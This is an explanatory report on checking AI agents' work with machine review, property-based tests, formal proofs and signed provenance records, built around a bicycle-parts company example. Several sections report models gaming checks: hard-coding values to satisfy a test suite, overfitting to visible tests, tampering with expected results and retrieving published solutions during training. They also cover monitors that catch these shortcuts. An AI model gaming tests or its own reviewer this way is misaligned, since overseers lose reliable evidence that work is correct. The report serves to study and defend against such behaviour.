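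The projects had merged all of these defects, so this third, like Anthropic's, is a share of errors that had already been missed once. The agreement between the two figures is encouraging but partly coincidental, because Pereira and colleagues used only Python projects, removed defects that a model classified as undetectable from the code, and tested models that were no longer the newest.

A newer model did much better on other tasks. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Claude Opus 5 reported a problem in the right file for 91.9% of the bugs and gave the correct diagnosis for 75%. The second figure matters more to whoever has to fix the bug, because a warning that identifies the right file but the wrong problem may mislead them.

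Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, tested whether machines raise the same issues as people. They turned human review comments into tests, had a coding agent revise each pull request according to the machine's comments, and ran the tests on the result. Four tools together passed about 40% of the tasks. This figure understates what the tools found. In one case, a human reviewer wanted to remove a 200-character limit on a database field. Claude Code also flagged the limit as too short but suggested raising it, so the revised code failed the test. The benchmark also gives no credit for valid points that the tools raised and the human reviewers did not.

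Machine reviewers do worst on code that looks right. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models on plausible but wrong patches. The Opus model accepted 88 of 165 wrong patches, or 53%. It seldom rejected correct ones, and it made fewer mistakes with a larger reasoning budget. It did worse when its reasoning relied on remembering the project's actual fix, accepting 71% of the wrong patches in those reviews and 46% in the others. Those patches may have been harder, but familiarity with the code did not prevent the mistakes.

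*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) shows why even a high rejection rate can mislead. In the paper's test, GPT-6 Astra rejected 59.6% of the wrong code but also 58.4% of the correct code, so its verdict gave almost no information about whether code was correct. Claude Opus 5.5 was the best of ten models at telling wrong code from correct code, but it still did poorly, rejecting 23.0% of the wrong code and 7.8% of the correct code.

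Precision is also hard to measure. *PROBE* (2026) had agents audit whole repositories and compared their findings with bugs that maintainers had fixed. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each found about 21% of those bugs with a precision of 10%. But a finding that matched no fix counted as wrong, even if it was a real bug that maintainers hadn't fixed.

Recall in these tests ranges from under a tenth to three quarters, depending on the model and on how well the errors are hidden. The bicycle-parts company can't determine its own reviewer's recall from these tests, but it could estimate it by planting errors in changes and counting how many the reviewer reports.

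### Agents that review other agents' work

In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) found 2.83 million pull requests made by agents in public repositories between January 2024 and mid-April 2026. Only 248,641 of them, or 8.8%, had at least one review by an AI product, so machine reviewers were far from reading everything. The true number is probably higher, because the study identified products by signatures and account names.

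The same product wrote and reviewed 208,145 of these pull requests, or 84%. A different product reviewed 45,269, and 4,773 had both kinds of review. The 84% mostly reflects GitHub Copilot, which reviewed 95.7% of its own pull requests in the dataset. These make up four fifths of the same-product total. OpenAI's Codex reviewed 54.1% of its own pull requests, and Claude Code reviewed almost none of its own.

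Copilot left an average of 2.35 comments on its own pull requests and 1.49 on those of other products, although one might expect a product to approve its own work with little comment. Two of the other three reviewers showed a similar difference. Most of the difference comes from a minority of pull requests with very many comments, and the two groups of changes may have differed in size or difficulty. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb also warn against treating products as if they were models. Two products can run on the same model, so a review by a different product isn't necessarily a second opinion.

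A reader quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Introduces Agent-Based Code Review for Claude Code* objected that Claude would be reviewing code that Claude had written. Trębacz says that OpenAI also uses the same model to write and review code, which creates a risk that the model learns to write code that passes its own review. OpenAI monitors this by comparing how often the reviewer finds actionable issues in Codex's code and in human-written code, and considers the reviewer similarly effective on both. This comparison would not reveal errors that the model misses both when writing and when reviewing.

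### What a clean review is worth

Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk, because a team may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee. A clean review makes a serious error less likely but doesn't rule it out. Suppose ten changes in a hundred contain a serious error, and the reviewer finds a third of those errors and raises no false alarms. About 97 changes come back clean, and nearly seven of them contain a serious error, so a clean review has reduced the risk from 10% to about 7%. A reviewer that found 75% of the errors would reduce it to just under 3%, a much larger improvement.

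The developers reply that they offer the reviewer as one layer among several. OpenAI reports that fewer merged pull requests now need a later bug fix, but gives no number. Anthropic's reviewer never approves a change. The company's *AI in the PR review loop* advises companies to require approval from the people who own the code, and to compare how many defects are caught before merging with how many are missed. The advice is sensible, but people can still approve a change without reading it.

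Developers can also mistake a missing review for one that found no problems. Anthropic's check returns a neutral result whether it finds problems, finds none, fails or times out, so developers have to read the check's title to know whether a review took place. Once a company reaches its monthly spending cap, the service skips further reviews and posts a comment saying so.

Ambiguous intent is a harder problem. A reviewer given only the code and its description may accept the description even when it is wrong. Every model tested in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* approved a faulty condition in a task from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, because a comment in the code and the pull request's description both stated what the condition was supposed to do.

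OpenAI's *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) describes how a team can write down what its reviewers know as short rules in a file kept beside the code. One rule protects the names of certain events in Codex's own software. If a programmer renamed an event from "completed" to "done", the code would still compile, but other programs waiting for the old name would stop receiving the event. In a test on known rule violations, the reviewer reported 98% of the required findings with such rules and 58.3% without them. OpenAI designed the test itself, and Srikanth notes that broad rules easily produce noise.

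For the refund change, Marta could write a rule that no refund may exceed the price the customer paid for the item. A machine reviewer could then use that rule to flag a ticket that specifies the list price. Nobody could write the rule about free delivery without first asking the sales manager what it should be.

A company also has to stop its agents from relaxing the rules in the same change that breaks them. Anthropic's reviewer takes its special review instructions from the main version of the code and never from the pull request, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

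### Reviewing the revenue analysis

An agent that emails a spreadsheet to a manager leaves a reviewer little to work with. The company would first have to make its agents submit the database query, the resulting table and the written conclusions together, and start a review of each submission. The reviewer would need read-only access to the database.

It could then follow the same steps as for code. The query joins payments to items shipped, which could count some payments more than once. To check, the reviewer adds up the payments table alone and gets $1.20 million, but the analysis reports $1.38 million. Refunds or different dates could also explain the gap, so the reviewer compares the totals separately for orders with one item and orders with several. The totals agree for orders with one item, and orders with several account for the whole excess. The reviewer ranks this finding above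 a mislabelled chart because the managers will use the total to order stock for spring. Its comment includes both sums, so a manager can verify it in a few minutes.

The reviewer can't decide what the managers mean by revenue, but it can point out that the query counts payments received and ask whether they wanted to count the value of goods delivered instead. Once they answer, the company can add the definition to its review rules so that the reviewer doesn't have to ask again for later analyses.

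There is less evidence for this use than for code. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on answers that a human rater had called flawless, most of them unrelated to code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second rater who could see the critique judged the answer substantially worse than its original rating in 24% of cases. Second raters without critiques did so for only 6% of the answers rated flawless. Part of the difference arises because CriticGPT had selected the suspicious answers, but that selection is also useful to a manager with forty reports to read.

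A reviewer's test of the total is also only as reliable as the data. If an import failed and a week of payments never reached the database, every check within the database could pass even though the total was too low. The reviewer would find the gap only by comparing the payments in the database with the card company's statements.

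## The case for deterministic tests, invariants and proofs

Comparing the payments table with the card company's statements takes no judgement, so a program can do it every night and block the revenue analysis if the totals differ. Supporters of deterministic checks want to do as much checking as possible this way, with people deciding beforehand what conditions the work must meet and a program testing whether it meets them.

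Such a check avoids several weaknesses of human and machine reviewers. It works the same way on the thousandth change of the day as on the first, and plausible text doesn't affect its result. In the Selenium task from the previous section, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment and the description both presented it as correct, but a test that exercised the condition would have failed regardless of the comment. Repeating a test usually costs a fraction of a cent, compared with $15–25 for one of Anthropic's machine reviews. An auditor who doubts the result can rerun the check on the same code and get the same answer.

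Leonardo de Moura argues that proof gives stronger assurance than code review or testing. He created Lean, a programming language in which a computer can also check mathematical proofs. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), he points out that Heartbleed, a bug in the OpenSSL encryption library that exposed private communications, survived two years of code review. Testing gives confidence, he writes, but it is hard to quantify how much, whereas proof "provides a guarantee" because it covers every possible input. He also warns that a capable system can fit its code to any fixed set of tests. He says that a C compiler built by Anthropic's agents, for example, hard-codes values to satisfy its test suite.

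Cost has kept most companies from working this way. Martin Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. Proving its 8,700 lines of C correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about half a working day per line of code. At that rate, sixty lines that calculate a refund would take the bicycle-parts company thirty working days. Kleppmann expects AI to change this, because language models are getting good at writing proofs and their mistakes do no harm, since the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the agent tries again. He would much rather have the AI prove that its code is correct than have people review it.

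### From types to proofs

Proof is the strongest kind of deterministic check. Stronger checks usually take more effort to set up, and most companies use only the weaker ones.

A type check runs before the program does. Programmers declare what kind of value each part of the code takes, and the compiler rejects code that mixes them up. If the company declares whole yen and US cents as separate types, code that passes one where the other belongs will not compile. The check covers every run of the program, but only for a simple kind of mistake. It would miss a refund that is a dollar too high, because the amount still has the right type.

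An example test runs the code on one input and compares the result with an answer that somebody worked out. For instance, it might check that a customer who paid $40 for a helmet and returns it gets $40 back. Anyone can read such a test, but it covers only one case, which its author has to think of.

A property-based test starts from an invariant, which is a statement that must hold for every input. A library then generates hundreds of inputs and checks whether any of them break it. Koen Claessen and John Hughes introduced the method in 2000 with QuickCheck, a tool for Haskell, and most widely used languages now have similar tools.

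A differential test runs two implementations on the same input and reports any difference in their outputs, so nobody has to work out the right answer. The company already has a second implementation of refunds in its old code, which refunds whole orders. Returning every item in an order one by one under the new code should pay back the same amount as refunding the whole order under the old code. De Moura similarly recommends using a slow program that is obviously correct as the specification for a fast one.

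Policy rules apply to configuration and structure. One rule might reject any migration that deletes a column in the same release that fills the replacement column. Another might forbid giving an agent's account write access to live payment data. These rules are crude, but they can stop a dangerous change without anyone needing to understand its purpose.

For a machine-checked proof, someone states a property in a formal language, a person or an AI writes an argument that the code satisfies it for every input, and a program checks each step. In Dafny, a language designed for this, the property goes in a clause attached to the code, such as *ensures refunded <= paid*. If the checker accepts the proof, no order can break that rule. The guarantee still depends on the proof's assumptions, such as how the card company handles a repeated request, and on the checker being correct. In Lean, the part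 of the checker that must be trusted is a small kernel.

### Invariants for the three pieces of work

These are the rules that the company could write for its refund code, revenue analysis and migration.

| Work | What must always hold | An error it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds | The refunds on an order never exceed what the customer paid | Partial refunds that add up to too much |
| | Sending the same request twice moves the money once (idempotence) | A second refund after a dropped connection |
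| | Nobody gets a refund for more units than they bought | Two staff members refunding the same item |
| | Returning every item pays back everything paid for the goods | Customers who receive too little |
| Revenue | Joining payments to items leaves each payment counted once | Orders with three items counted three times |
| | The total matches the ledger for the same dates and the same definition of revenue | Missing refunds, wrong dates |
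| | Each day's payments match the card company's statement | A failed import |
| Migration | The table has as many rows afterwards as before | Deleted or duplicated rows |
| | Every payment that had an amount still has one | Amounts lost because the currency was blank |
| | The payment software reads the same amount for every payment | Yen amounts inflated a hundredfold |
| | On a copy of the database, reversing the migration restores the original table | Any loss that cannot be undone |

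The migration needs more than one invariant. The agents' faulty script would pass the most obvious check, counting rows, because it leaves every row in place and only fails to fill in some amounts. Reversing the migration on a copy would expose the missing amounts, but not the yen error, because multiplying by one hundred and then dividing by one hundred gives back the original number. To find that error, the company has to compare what the payment software reads from the old column with what it reads from the new one.

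Invariants can also catch a mistake in the ticket. If the refund code paid back the list price, as the ticket first specified, a customer who used a voucher and returned the whole order would get back more than they paid. That would break the first rule in the table. The rule catches the mistake because somebody wrote it for refunds in general, before this ticket existed.

### A property-based test, worked through

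After Marta's correction, the ticket asks for the price paid. That is clear for an item on sale but not for an order with a voucher, because the customer paid one amount for everything. The agent spreads the voucher over the items in proportion to their list prices. If an item has list price p, the list prices on the order add up to P and the customer paid A, then

refund = p × A / P, rounded to the nearest cent.

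The agent adds two example tests, one for an order without a voucher and one for two $10 items with $2 off. Both pass.

The property-based test generates orders of one to ten items, with random prices and a random voucher. For each order, it refunds every item once and checks that the total refunded does not exceed the amount paid. After a few dozen orders, it reports a failure on an order with a $3 voucher.

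| Item | List price | Exact share of the payment | Refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helmet | $34.99 | $33.147 | $33.15 |
| Chain | $12.99 | $12.306 | $12.31 |
| Inner tube | $8.99 | $8.517 | $8.52 |
| Total | $56.97 | $53.97 | $53.98 |

All three shares round up, so the customer gets back a cent too much. If prices and vouchers vary freely, about one in eight orders with three items fails like this. Someone choosing examples by hand would probably choose round numbers and miss the error.

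The library then shrinks the input by trying simpler orders until it finds the simplest one that still fails. It ends with two items listed at one cent each and a one-cent voucher. The customer paid one cent, so each item's share is half a cent. Each refund rounds up to one cent, so the shop refunds two cents in total. An engineer can see the cause at once, which would be harder with ten items at odd prices.

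The quickest repair is to round every refund down. The test now passes, but a customer who returns the order in the table gets $53.95, two cents less than they paid. Code that never refunds anybody would also pass, since zero never exceeds the payment. The company therefore also needs the rule that returning every item refunds the full payment. To satisfy both rules, the code can work out the total due for all items returned so far, round that, and subtract what it has already refunded. For the order in the table, this gives refunds of $33.15, $12.30 and $8.52, which add up to $53.97.

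An error of a cent per order is small, but the same test, unchanged, would also catch a version that ignored the voucher entirely, and it can run on every later change to the refund code. A similar test could generate sequences of events, including dropped connections and repeated requests, to look for duplicate refunds.

### How much verified code AI can write

One striking demonstration involves zlib, a widely used compression library. De Moura reports that Claude, a general-purpose model without special training in proofs, converted it to Lean with minimal human guidance. The Lean version passed the library's existing tests, and Claude then proved that decompressing compressed data always returns the original. According to AI Engineer's account of a conference talk (2026), the work took about a week and the proof was 32,000 lines long.

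The plain-language requirement had no size limit, but the theorem covered only data smaller than one gibibyte. De Moura attributes the limit to the way Claude built its proof and expects such artefacts to disappear. A later version, in slides from Lean (2026), replaces the fixed limit with a maximum output size that the caller sets. The theorem also doesn't require compression to make data smaller, so it would hold for a pair of functions that return their input unchanged. Only the ordinary tests rule that out.

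Benchmarks show fast progress on the narrower task of completing a proof. DafnyBench consists of 782 Dafny programs with specifications, and a model has to supply the hints that let the verifier accept them. The best result at its release was about 68%. *DafnyPro* (2026) reports 86% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, after repairing 70 programs that did not compile. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports about 89% for the strongest single model and 96% for all the tested models together.

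Writing the code as well is harder. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes a benchmark of more than 12,000 problems in which models must write verified code from a formal specification. Lean was the hardest of the benchmark's three languages, with a success rate of 27% at release.

Companies usually start from a sentence in a ticket, not a formal specification, and success rates from there are much lower. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 write the specification, the code and the proof. It succeeded end to end in 7.79% of attempts, with ten attempts at each of 687 programming-contest problems. The paper cites 5.51% for GPT-5.5 and 1.88% for Opus 4.7 working alone, though the set-ups differed too much for a fair comparison. Newer models would probably do better,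 but a company that required a full proof for every ticket in 2026 would have shipped very little.

Vempaty and colleagues also show that code can count as "verified" when nothing has checked that its result is right. They reproduced an earlier system that generates Dafny code, and the verifier accepted 99.1% of its answers to a set of simple problems. But 94.7% of the accepted answers had no "ensures" clause, so the verifier had confirmed only that the code was well-formed and would finish running. Just 1.9% had a clause that referred to a separately stated specification. This figure somewhat understates how many answers had useful checks, since a clause can state a useful property without referring to one. The earlier system's instructions had not asked for such clauses, and Vempaty and colleagues blame the way people report these results rather than the system.

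Their own system did require every proof to refer to a stated specification, but between 11% and 15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests. In most of these cases the specification had probably left out part of the requirement, although a faulty hidden test or an error in translating Dafny to Rust would cause the same failure. *SkillForge* (2026), another system for writing Dafny programs, avoids confusing verification with correct behaviour by counting separately how many programs pass the verifier and how many behave like a reference implementation.

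De Moura writes that "a proof cannot be gamed". This is true once the right property is fixed, but an agent that chooses its own property can choose one that is easy to prove. He acknowledges that specifications raise the question of who decides what "correct" means. Kleppmann also expects the difficulty to move to defining the specification, which he considers progress because writing a specification is much quicker than writing a proof by hand.

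### Checks that pass the wrong work

No deterministic check can catch errors in behaviour it doesn't cover. If the AI that writes the code also writes the tests, the tests can repeat its misreading of the ticket.

Christo Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, calls machine review circular when nothing outside the code states what the code should do, because the reviewer can only compare the code with itself. He therefore proposes an executable specification, a set of scenarios in structured English that a program runs as tests. A scenario might read, "Given an order paid with a voucher, when the customer returns every item, then the refund equals the amount paid." In his scheme, people settle the scenarios first, the tests check the code's behaviour, and machine reviewers mainly handle what the tests don't cover, such as a half-finished reorganisation of the code.

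He supports the argument with three small experiments. Each used five functions with one planted error apiece. AI reviewers checked each function five times without a specification, and scenarios written for those errors ran as tests. In the first experiment, the errors were textbook ones, and Claude found all of them every time, contrary to his hypothesis. In the second, the errors broke conventions of particular trades. Claude found three of them in every run and a fourth in four of five runs, but it never noticed that a function interpolated interest rates linearly where bond markets use a logarithmic method. In the third, four products missed a violation of a medical coding rule in all twenty runs. The rule says that certain codes cannot be the main diagnosis. The scenarios caught every error in all three experiments.

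The scenarios' perfect score is uninformative, as Zietsman acknowledges, because their author knew where the errors were. In the second experiment, the comments at the top of the functions accidentally stated the conventions at first, so Claude was checking the code against them, and Zietsman had to remove them to test review without a specification. In OpenAI's test of written review rules, a machine reviewer found far more violations when it had the rules. Both results suggest that writing a convention down helps even if no program can execute it. The argument for executable specifications therefore rests on their low cost and repeatable verdicts, which Zietsman's experiments did not test.

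Zietsman also sorts defects by whether a specification could catch them, in a taxonomy he calls untested. Some defects, like the rounding error in the refund code, need only a scenario that nobody has written yet. Others involve too many combinations to list, appear only in a running system, or concern the structure of the code. The last group is errors in the specification itself, which lead the tests to confirm the wrong behaviour. The boundaries between these groups are loose. Zietsman places failures during a partial network outage among the errors that appear only in a running system, yet Marta's test simulates such an outage by dropping a connection.

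*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), from the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models, is more pessimistic. It argues that a check should be practical at scale, reflect what people actually want, and resist exploitation by the generator, but that no check meets all three criteria. Tests are practical at scale and fairly robust, but cover only "a thin layer of intent". AI judges capture more of the intent but are easier to exploit, and human experts are too slow. A better generator will also find the gaps in a check that used to be good enough, so the paper concludes that developers have to keep rebuilding their checks as generators improve.

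The evidence comes from training, where a model earns a reward when its code passes the tests. An automated review of one model's attempts classed 30% as overfitting to tests that the model could see and 3.7% as tampering with the expected results. Attempts that used these shortcuts passed less often than average. But the 4.3% of attempts that retrieved the published solution passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall.

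The team then trained one version of the model with a monitor that penalised such shortcuts and one without. The table gives averages over three benchmarks, and its first row is the sum of the other two rows.

| Share of attempts | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Passed without a detected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |

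Anyone choosing by pass rate alone would have picked the version trained without the monitor, even though it solved far fewer problems honestly. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the same kind of monitor trained the model and scored it, and the model may have learned shortcuts that the monitor misses. An agent that keeps revising its code until the tests pass is under a milder form of the same pressure, so the problem is relevant to the bicycle-parts company even though it does not train models.

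### How often the tests themselves are wrong

The best-studied tests of AI-written code are those in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source projects. A model gets a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and its change must pass tests that it cannot see. Before OpenAI released the set in 2024, three experts reviewed each problem to remove faulty ones.

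OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of these problems, the ones that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them (about 82). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't mention. For example, one test for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, imported a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution failed if it gave the function another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. One such problem came from a change to the mathematics library SymPy that fixed three issues. The tests covered all three, but the description covered only one.

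OpenAI chose problems that a model had struggled with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole set. The 82 faulty problems are about 16% of the 500, which is a minimum because the problems it didn't audit may also be faulty. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had called the benchmark's error rate relatively low in an earlier analysis. A 16% error rate matters little when comparing a weak model with a strong one, but it matters a great deal when comparing the best models, which already score around 80%.

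OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes three points at which people checked the material, including the relevance of the tests. Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, a screening tool flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of these faulty. Five software developers judged 249 faulty. The two reviews agreed in 74% of cases, so experienced people often disagree about whether a test is wrong. In one task, the description asked for a single space but the hidden test expected two.

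OpenAI had a commercial interest in the outcome, because its Codex agent had scored much lower on this benchmark than on others. But the faults it describes are specific enough for outsiders to check. The Decoder reports OpenAI's plausible explanation that the projects' developers wrote these tests to verify one particular change, so the tests are often too strict for any other solution. Most companies write tests for the same purpose, so a company whose agents rewrite old code should expect some correct code to fail because the test is wrong.

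Most of these faults make tests reject good work, which wastes time but lets no errors through. The SWE-Bench Pro audit also found the opposite problem, tests so shallow that incomplete solutions passed. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied this problem by asking four developers who maintain three of the projects in SWE-bench to review 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that the maintainers would have turned down about half of the changes that passed the tests. They also approved only 68% of the human-written solutions that their projects had accepted. After METR adjusted for this strictness, the share they would merge was still, on average, about 24 percentage points below the share that passed the tests.

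Many rejections concerned style or project standards, which nobody expected these tests to cover. But what METR calls "a meaningful chunk" involved basic functional errors, where the change passed every test but did not solve the problem. The five models dated from 2024 and 2025, and their faults shifted over that time from broken functions towards poor code quality, so the figures for current models may be better. The tests would not cover any more than before, however, and a stronger model's remaining errors would still be ones they don't catch.

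### Short specifications that people own

Advocates propose that people review the specification instead of the code. Nobody can closely read all the code that a company's agents write, but the eleven invariants for the bicycle-parts company fit on one page, and most of them will still apply to next year's changes. Even without being able to read the refund code, the sales manager can read the invariant "returning every item pays back everything paid for the goods" and object that it leaves out delivery charges.

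AI can also help write specifications. Zietsman cites a study at BMW in which a tool drafted test scenarios from tickets in under five minutes, and developers reported that this often saved them a full day per feature. But people may approve a draft specification as casually as they approve code. It helps to keep the specification short and to name someone who must answer for each rule. For example, Marta could answer for the refund rules and the finance manager for the definition of revenue.

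The agent must not be able to change the tests used to check its work. The company can keep these tests in a directory that the agent's account cannot write to, and run the copy in the main version of the code rather than the one in the pull request. The agent may still add its own tests to help it work, but these don't count towards acceptance. Since agents overfit to tests they can see, the company should keep a few hidden.

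People can check a specification before they rely on it. A new test for a missing feature should fail on the old code. The Qwen Team requires each set of tests to fail before the fix and pass after it, and has an agent repair any set that does not. Vempaty and colleagues recommend running a formal specification on results known to be wrong. If the specification accepts one, it is too weak. Running this check on a version of the refund code that refunds nothing would have shown that the cap on refunds is not enough. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, asks benchmark publishers to disclose audit results and the hidden requirements their tests assume. The same disclosure would help a company, because its engineers could then tell whether a failing test reflects a business rule or an accident of the old code.

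Errors in tests matter more once agents cannot edit the tests. An agent with no way to object to a wrong test will either give up or change correct code to fit it. It should be able to report the conflict and leave the decision to the test's owner.

At the bicycle-parts company, such a report might come in the first month. Staff sometimes give a customer an extra $10 when a parcel arrives damaged, and they record it as part of the refund. If the customer returns the whole order, the recorded refund exceeds the payment, which Marta's rule forbids, so the agent's next change fails a test built from real orders. The code and the rule are both correct. Marta and the finance manager decide to record compensation separately from refunds, which also corrects an unnoticed error in the revenue analysis.

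## The case for provenance records

When Marta and the finance manager separated compensation from refunds, they corrected future revenue analyses, but the old ones still contain the error. If the company has kept provenance records, it can search for every analysis that used the refunds table. Otherwise somebody has to go through old emails and spreadsheets to find them.

Supporters of provenance records accept that agents produce more work than anyone can inspect. They argue that an organisation can still control how the work is made and, after a failure, find everything made the same way. A jam factory does this by controlling its kitchen and printing a batch number on each lid, because it can't taste every jar.

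Suppose the agent that wrote the migration had read an old internal note that wrongly gave every currency two decimal places. Once the yen error appears, the company can search its records for that note and find, say, eleven other changes made by agents that had read it. Marta can check those in a day, but she could not recheck everything the agents wrote that quarter.

Software security engineers have developed this approach furthest. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is an industry specification for showing that a program was built from the expected source code by the expected process. One of its principles is "Trust platforms, verify artifacts". An engineer thoroughly examines the platform that builds the software, and a program then confirms that each new version came from that platform. The amount of human work stays almost constant however many versions are built.

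### A record of the refund change

A useful record identifies the work by its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the data. Changing a single character produces a different hash, and with a modern algorithm nobody can feasibly construct different data with the same hash. This is an abridged record for the part of the refund change that calculates amounts. The agent platform is the software that runs the agent and passes its requests to the model and the tools.

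| Part of the record | Entry | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Commit 9f2c…e17b, four files, 96 changed lines | Code host |
| Inputs | Previous commit 41bd…0c55; third revision of the ticket ("price paid"); fifth revision of the refund rules | Agent platform |
| Model and settings | Model requested, model version reported by the provider, reasoning effort, version of the agent software | Agent platform |
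| Instructions | Hashes of the standing instructions and of the colleague's request | Agent platform |
| Tool calls | 63 calls, none outside the payment code; hash of the full log | Agent platform |
| Checks | Property-based tests: first version failed (a cent too much), second failed (two cents too little), third passed | Test system |
| Approvals | Sales manager, on delivery charges; Marta, on commit 9f2c…e17b at 15:42 | Code host |

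The record lists the failed versions because a final "passed" would not show them. If an agent needed thirty attempts to pass a test, a reviewer should look for code that merely fits the test. The model entry gives both the model requested and the model that responded, because a provider may use a particular version of the requested model, or a fallback.

In SLSA, provenance is meant to let people verify that software was built as expected and to let them rebuild it. Rebuilding is much harder with AI because a model given the same instructions twice may write different code. The company therefore has to keep the output and the session log as well as the instructions.

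### Signing and verifying one attestation

Each entry is more useful if others can check who made it. An attestation is a signed statement about a particular piece of work, and in-toto provides a common format for attestations. SLSA recommends this format for its own provenance. SLSA (2025) announced its current version, 1.2, in November 2025. That version added a Source Track, which covers how people write, review and manage source code. Version 1.2.0 of in-toto's framework added a format for simple verification results, according to the release notes reproduced in GitLab's *Go*.

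In a guest post published by SLSA (2023), in-toto's maintainers work through an example with separate attestations for the human review, the test results and the build. The bicycle-parts company can do the same. When the refund tests finish, the test system writes a statement like this, shortened here:

```
{
  "_type":         "in-toto Statement, v1",
  "subject":       [{ "name": "refund-code",
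                      "digest": { "gitCommit": "9f2c…e17b" } }],
  "predicateType": "test-result, v0.1",
  "predicate":     { "result": "PASSED",
                     "passedTests": ["examples", "properties"],
                     "failedTests": [] }
}
```

The subject is the work the statement is about, and the predicate is the claim. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, programs match the subject only by its hash, so giving another file the name "refund-code" does not transfer the test result to it.

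The test system then signs the statement with a private key that only it holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce one. The signature covers more than the statement. Sigstore's *package dsse* defines the signed bytes as a version label, the length of the statement's type, the type itself, the length of the statement and finally the statement. For a statement of 400 bytes, they begin

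DSSEv1 28 application/vnd.in-toto+json 400

and the statement follows. Because the signature covers the type and both lengths, nobody can pass off the same bytes as a different kind of document. The system puts the statement, its type and the signature into one file, called an envelope.

Before the refund change goes live, a release program verifies the envelope. SLSA's *Build* guide to verification describes the procedure for build provenance, and the steps for a test result are much the same.

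1. Check the signature against the public keys that the company trusts.
2. Confirm that the hash in the statement matches the commit awaiting release.
3. Confirm that the statement is of the expected type.
4. Confirm that this signer may make this kind of statement. The test system's key must not be valid for Marta's approval.
5. Compare the contents with what the company expects, in this case a pass on both named sets of tests.

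But customers use a built program, not a commit, so the build platform signs another attestation. Its subject is the hash of the finished program, and it lists the commit as an input. For this attestation, the release program also checks that the code came from the company's own repository and that nobody supplied unexpected build settings. It can then sign a summary of what it verified so that later systems don't have to repeat those checks.

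This procedure prevents the common mistake of releasing a change made after approval. If the agent makes one more small correction after Marta approves, the new commit has a different hash. Neither her approval nor the test result applies to that commit, so the release program blocks it until she has reviewed it.

SLSA's build format has no standard field for a model or its instructions. Companies may add their own fields, though, and in-toto allows new types of statement. Patchwork, a small tool for recording agent sessions, can attach an in-toto statement about the session to each commit. Version 0.6.9 leaves this option off by default because the format is still changing.

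### What a signature proves

VirtusLab's *Signing and Verifying Artifacts* describes a signature check as testing only whether a trusted signer authorised this exact piece of work. If nobody has stolen the key, a valid signature proves that the key's owner made a particular statement about particular bytes. It doesn't prove that the statement is true or that the work is correct.

The test system would also sign "passed" for tests that check almost nothing. Marta's signature shows that she approved the commit, but she may not have read it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people approved about half of all pull requests without comment, and each of those approvals could have become a valid attestation.

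SLSA explicitly excludes code quality, and its examples are mostly attacks. At Codecov, an attacker used leaked credentials to replace a file that customers downloaded, and provenance would have shown that the replacement had not come from the usual build. At SolarWinds, attackers altered the build platform, and the company then signed the altered software with its own valid signatures.

Provenance records protect less well against an agent's mistakes than against an intruder, because those mistakes usually involve no tampering. When the agent counts payments three times, the company has authorised the agent, the query has run as written, and every signature on the result would verify. The records still ensure that the tests and reviews apply to the version the company releases, and they help people trace an error once they know about it.

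### The source of every figure and citation

For a data analysis, the equivalent record is called data lineage, and it connects each figure to the data and calculations behind it. Some data tools automatically record part of it in OpenLineage, an open format that lists each job with the datasets it read and wrote. A report for managers also needs a source for every claim from outside the company.

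| Statement in the analysis | Origin | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Payments in the quarter were $1.20 million | Query 7 on the payments table as of 2 October; 20,000 payments in, 20,000 rows out | Total matches the card company's statement |
| That is 9% more than in the previous quarter | The figure above and the one in July's analysis | A program repeats the calculation |
| The market for bicycle parts grew by 3% | Trade association report, page 12, with a stored copy | The quoted sentence occurs in the copy |
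| The shop should order 10% more tyres | The agent's inference from the rows above | The managers decide |

In the faulty analysis, which reported $1.38 million, the first row would have shown 20,000 payments going in and 23,000 rows coming out. A manager who doesn't know what a join is could still ask where the extra 3,000 rows came from. The last row separates the agent's advice from the facts, so nobody mistakes the 10% for something the company measured.

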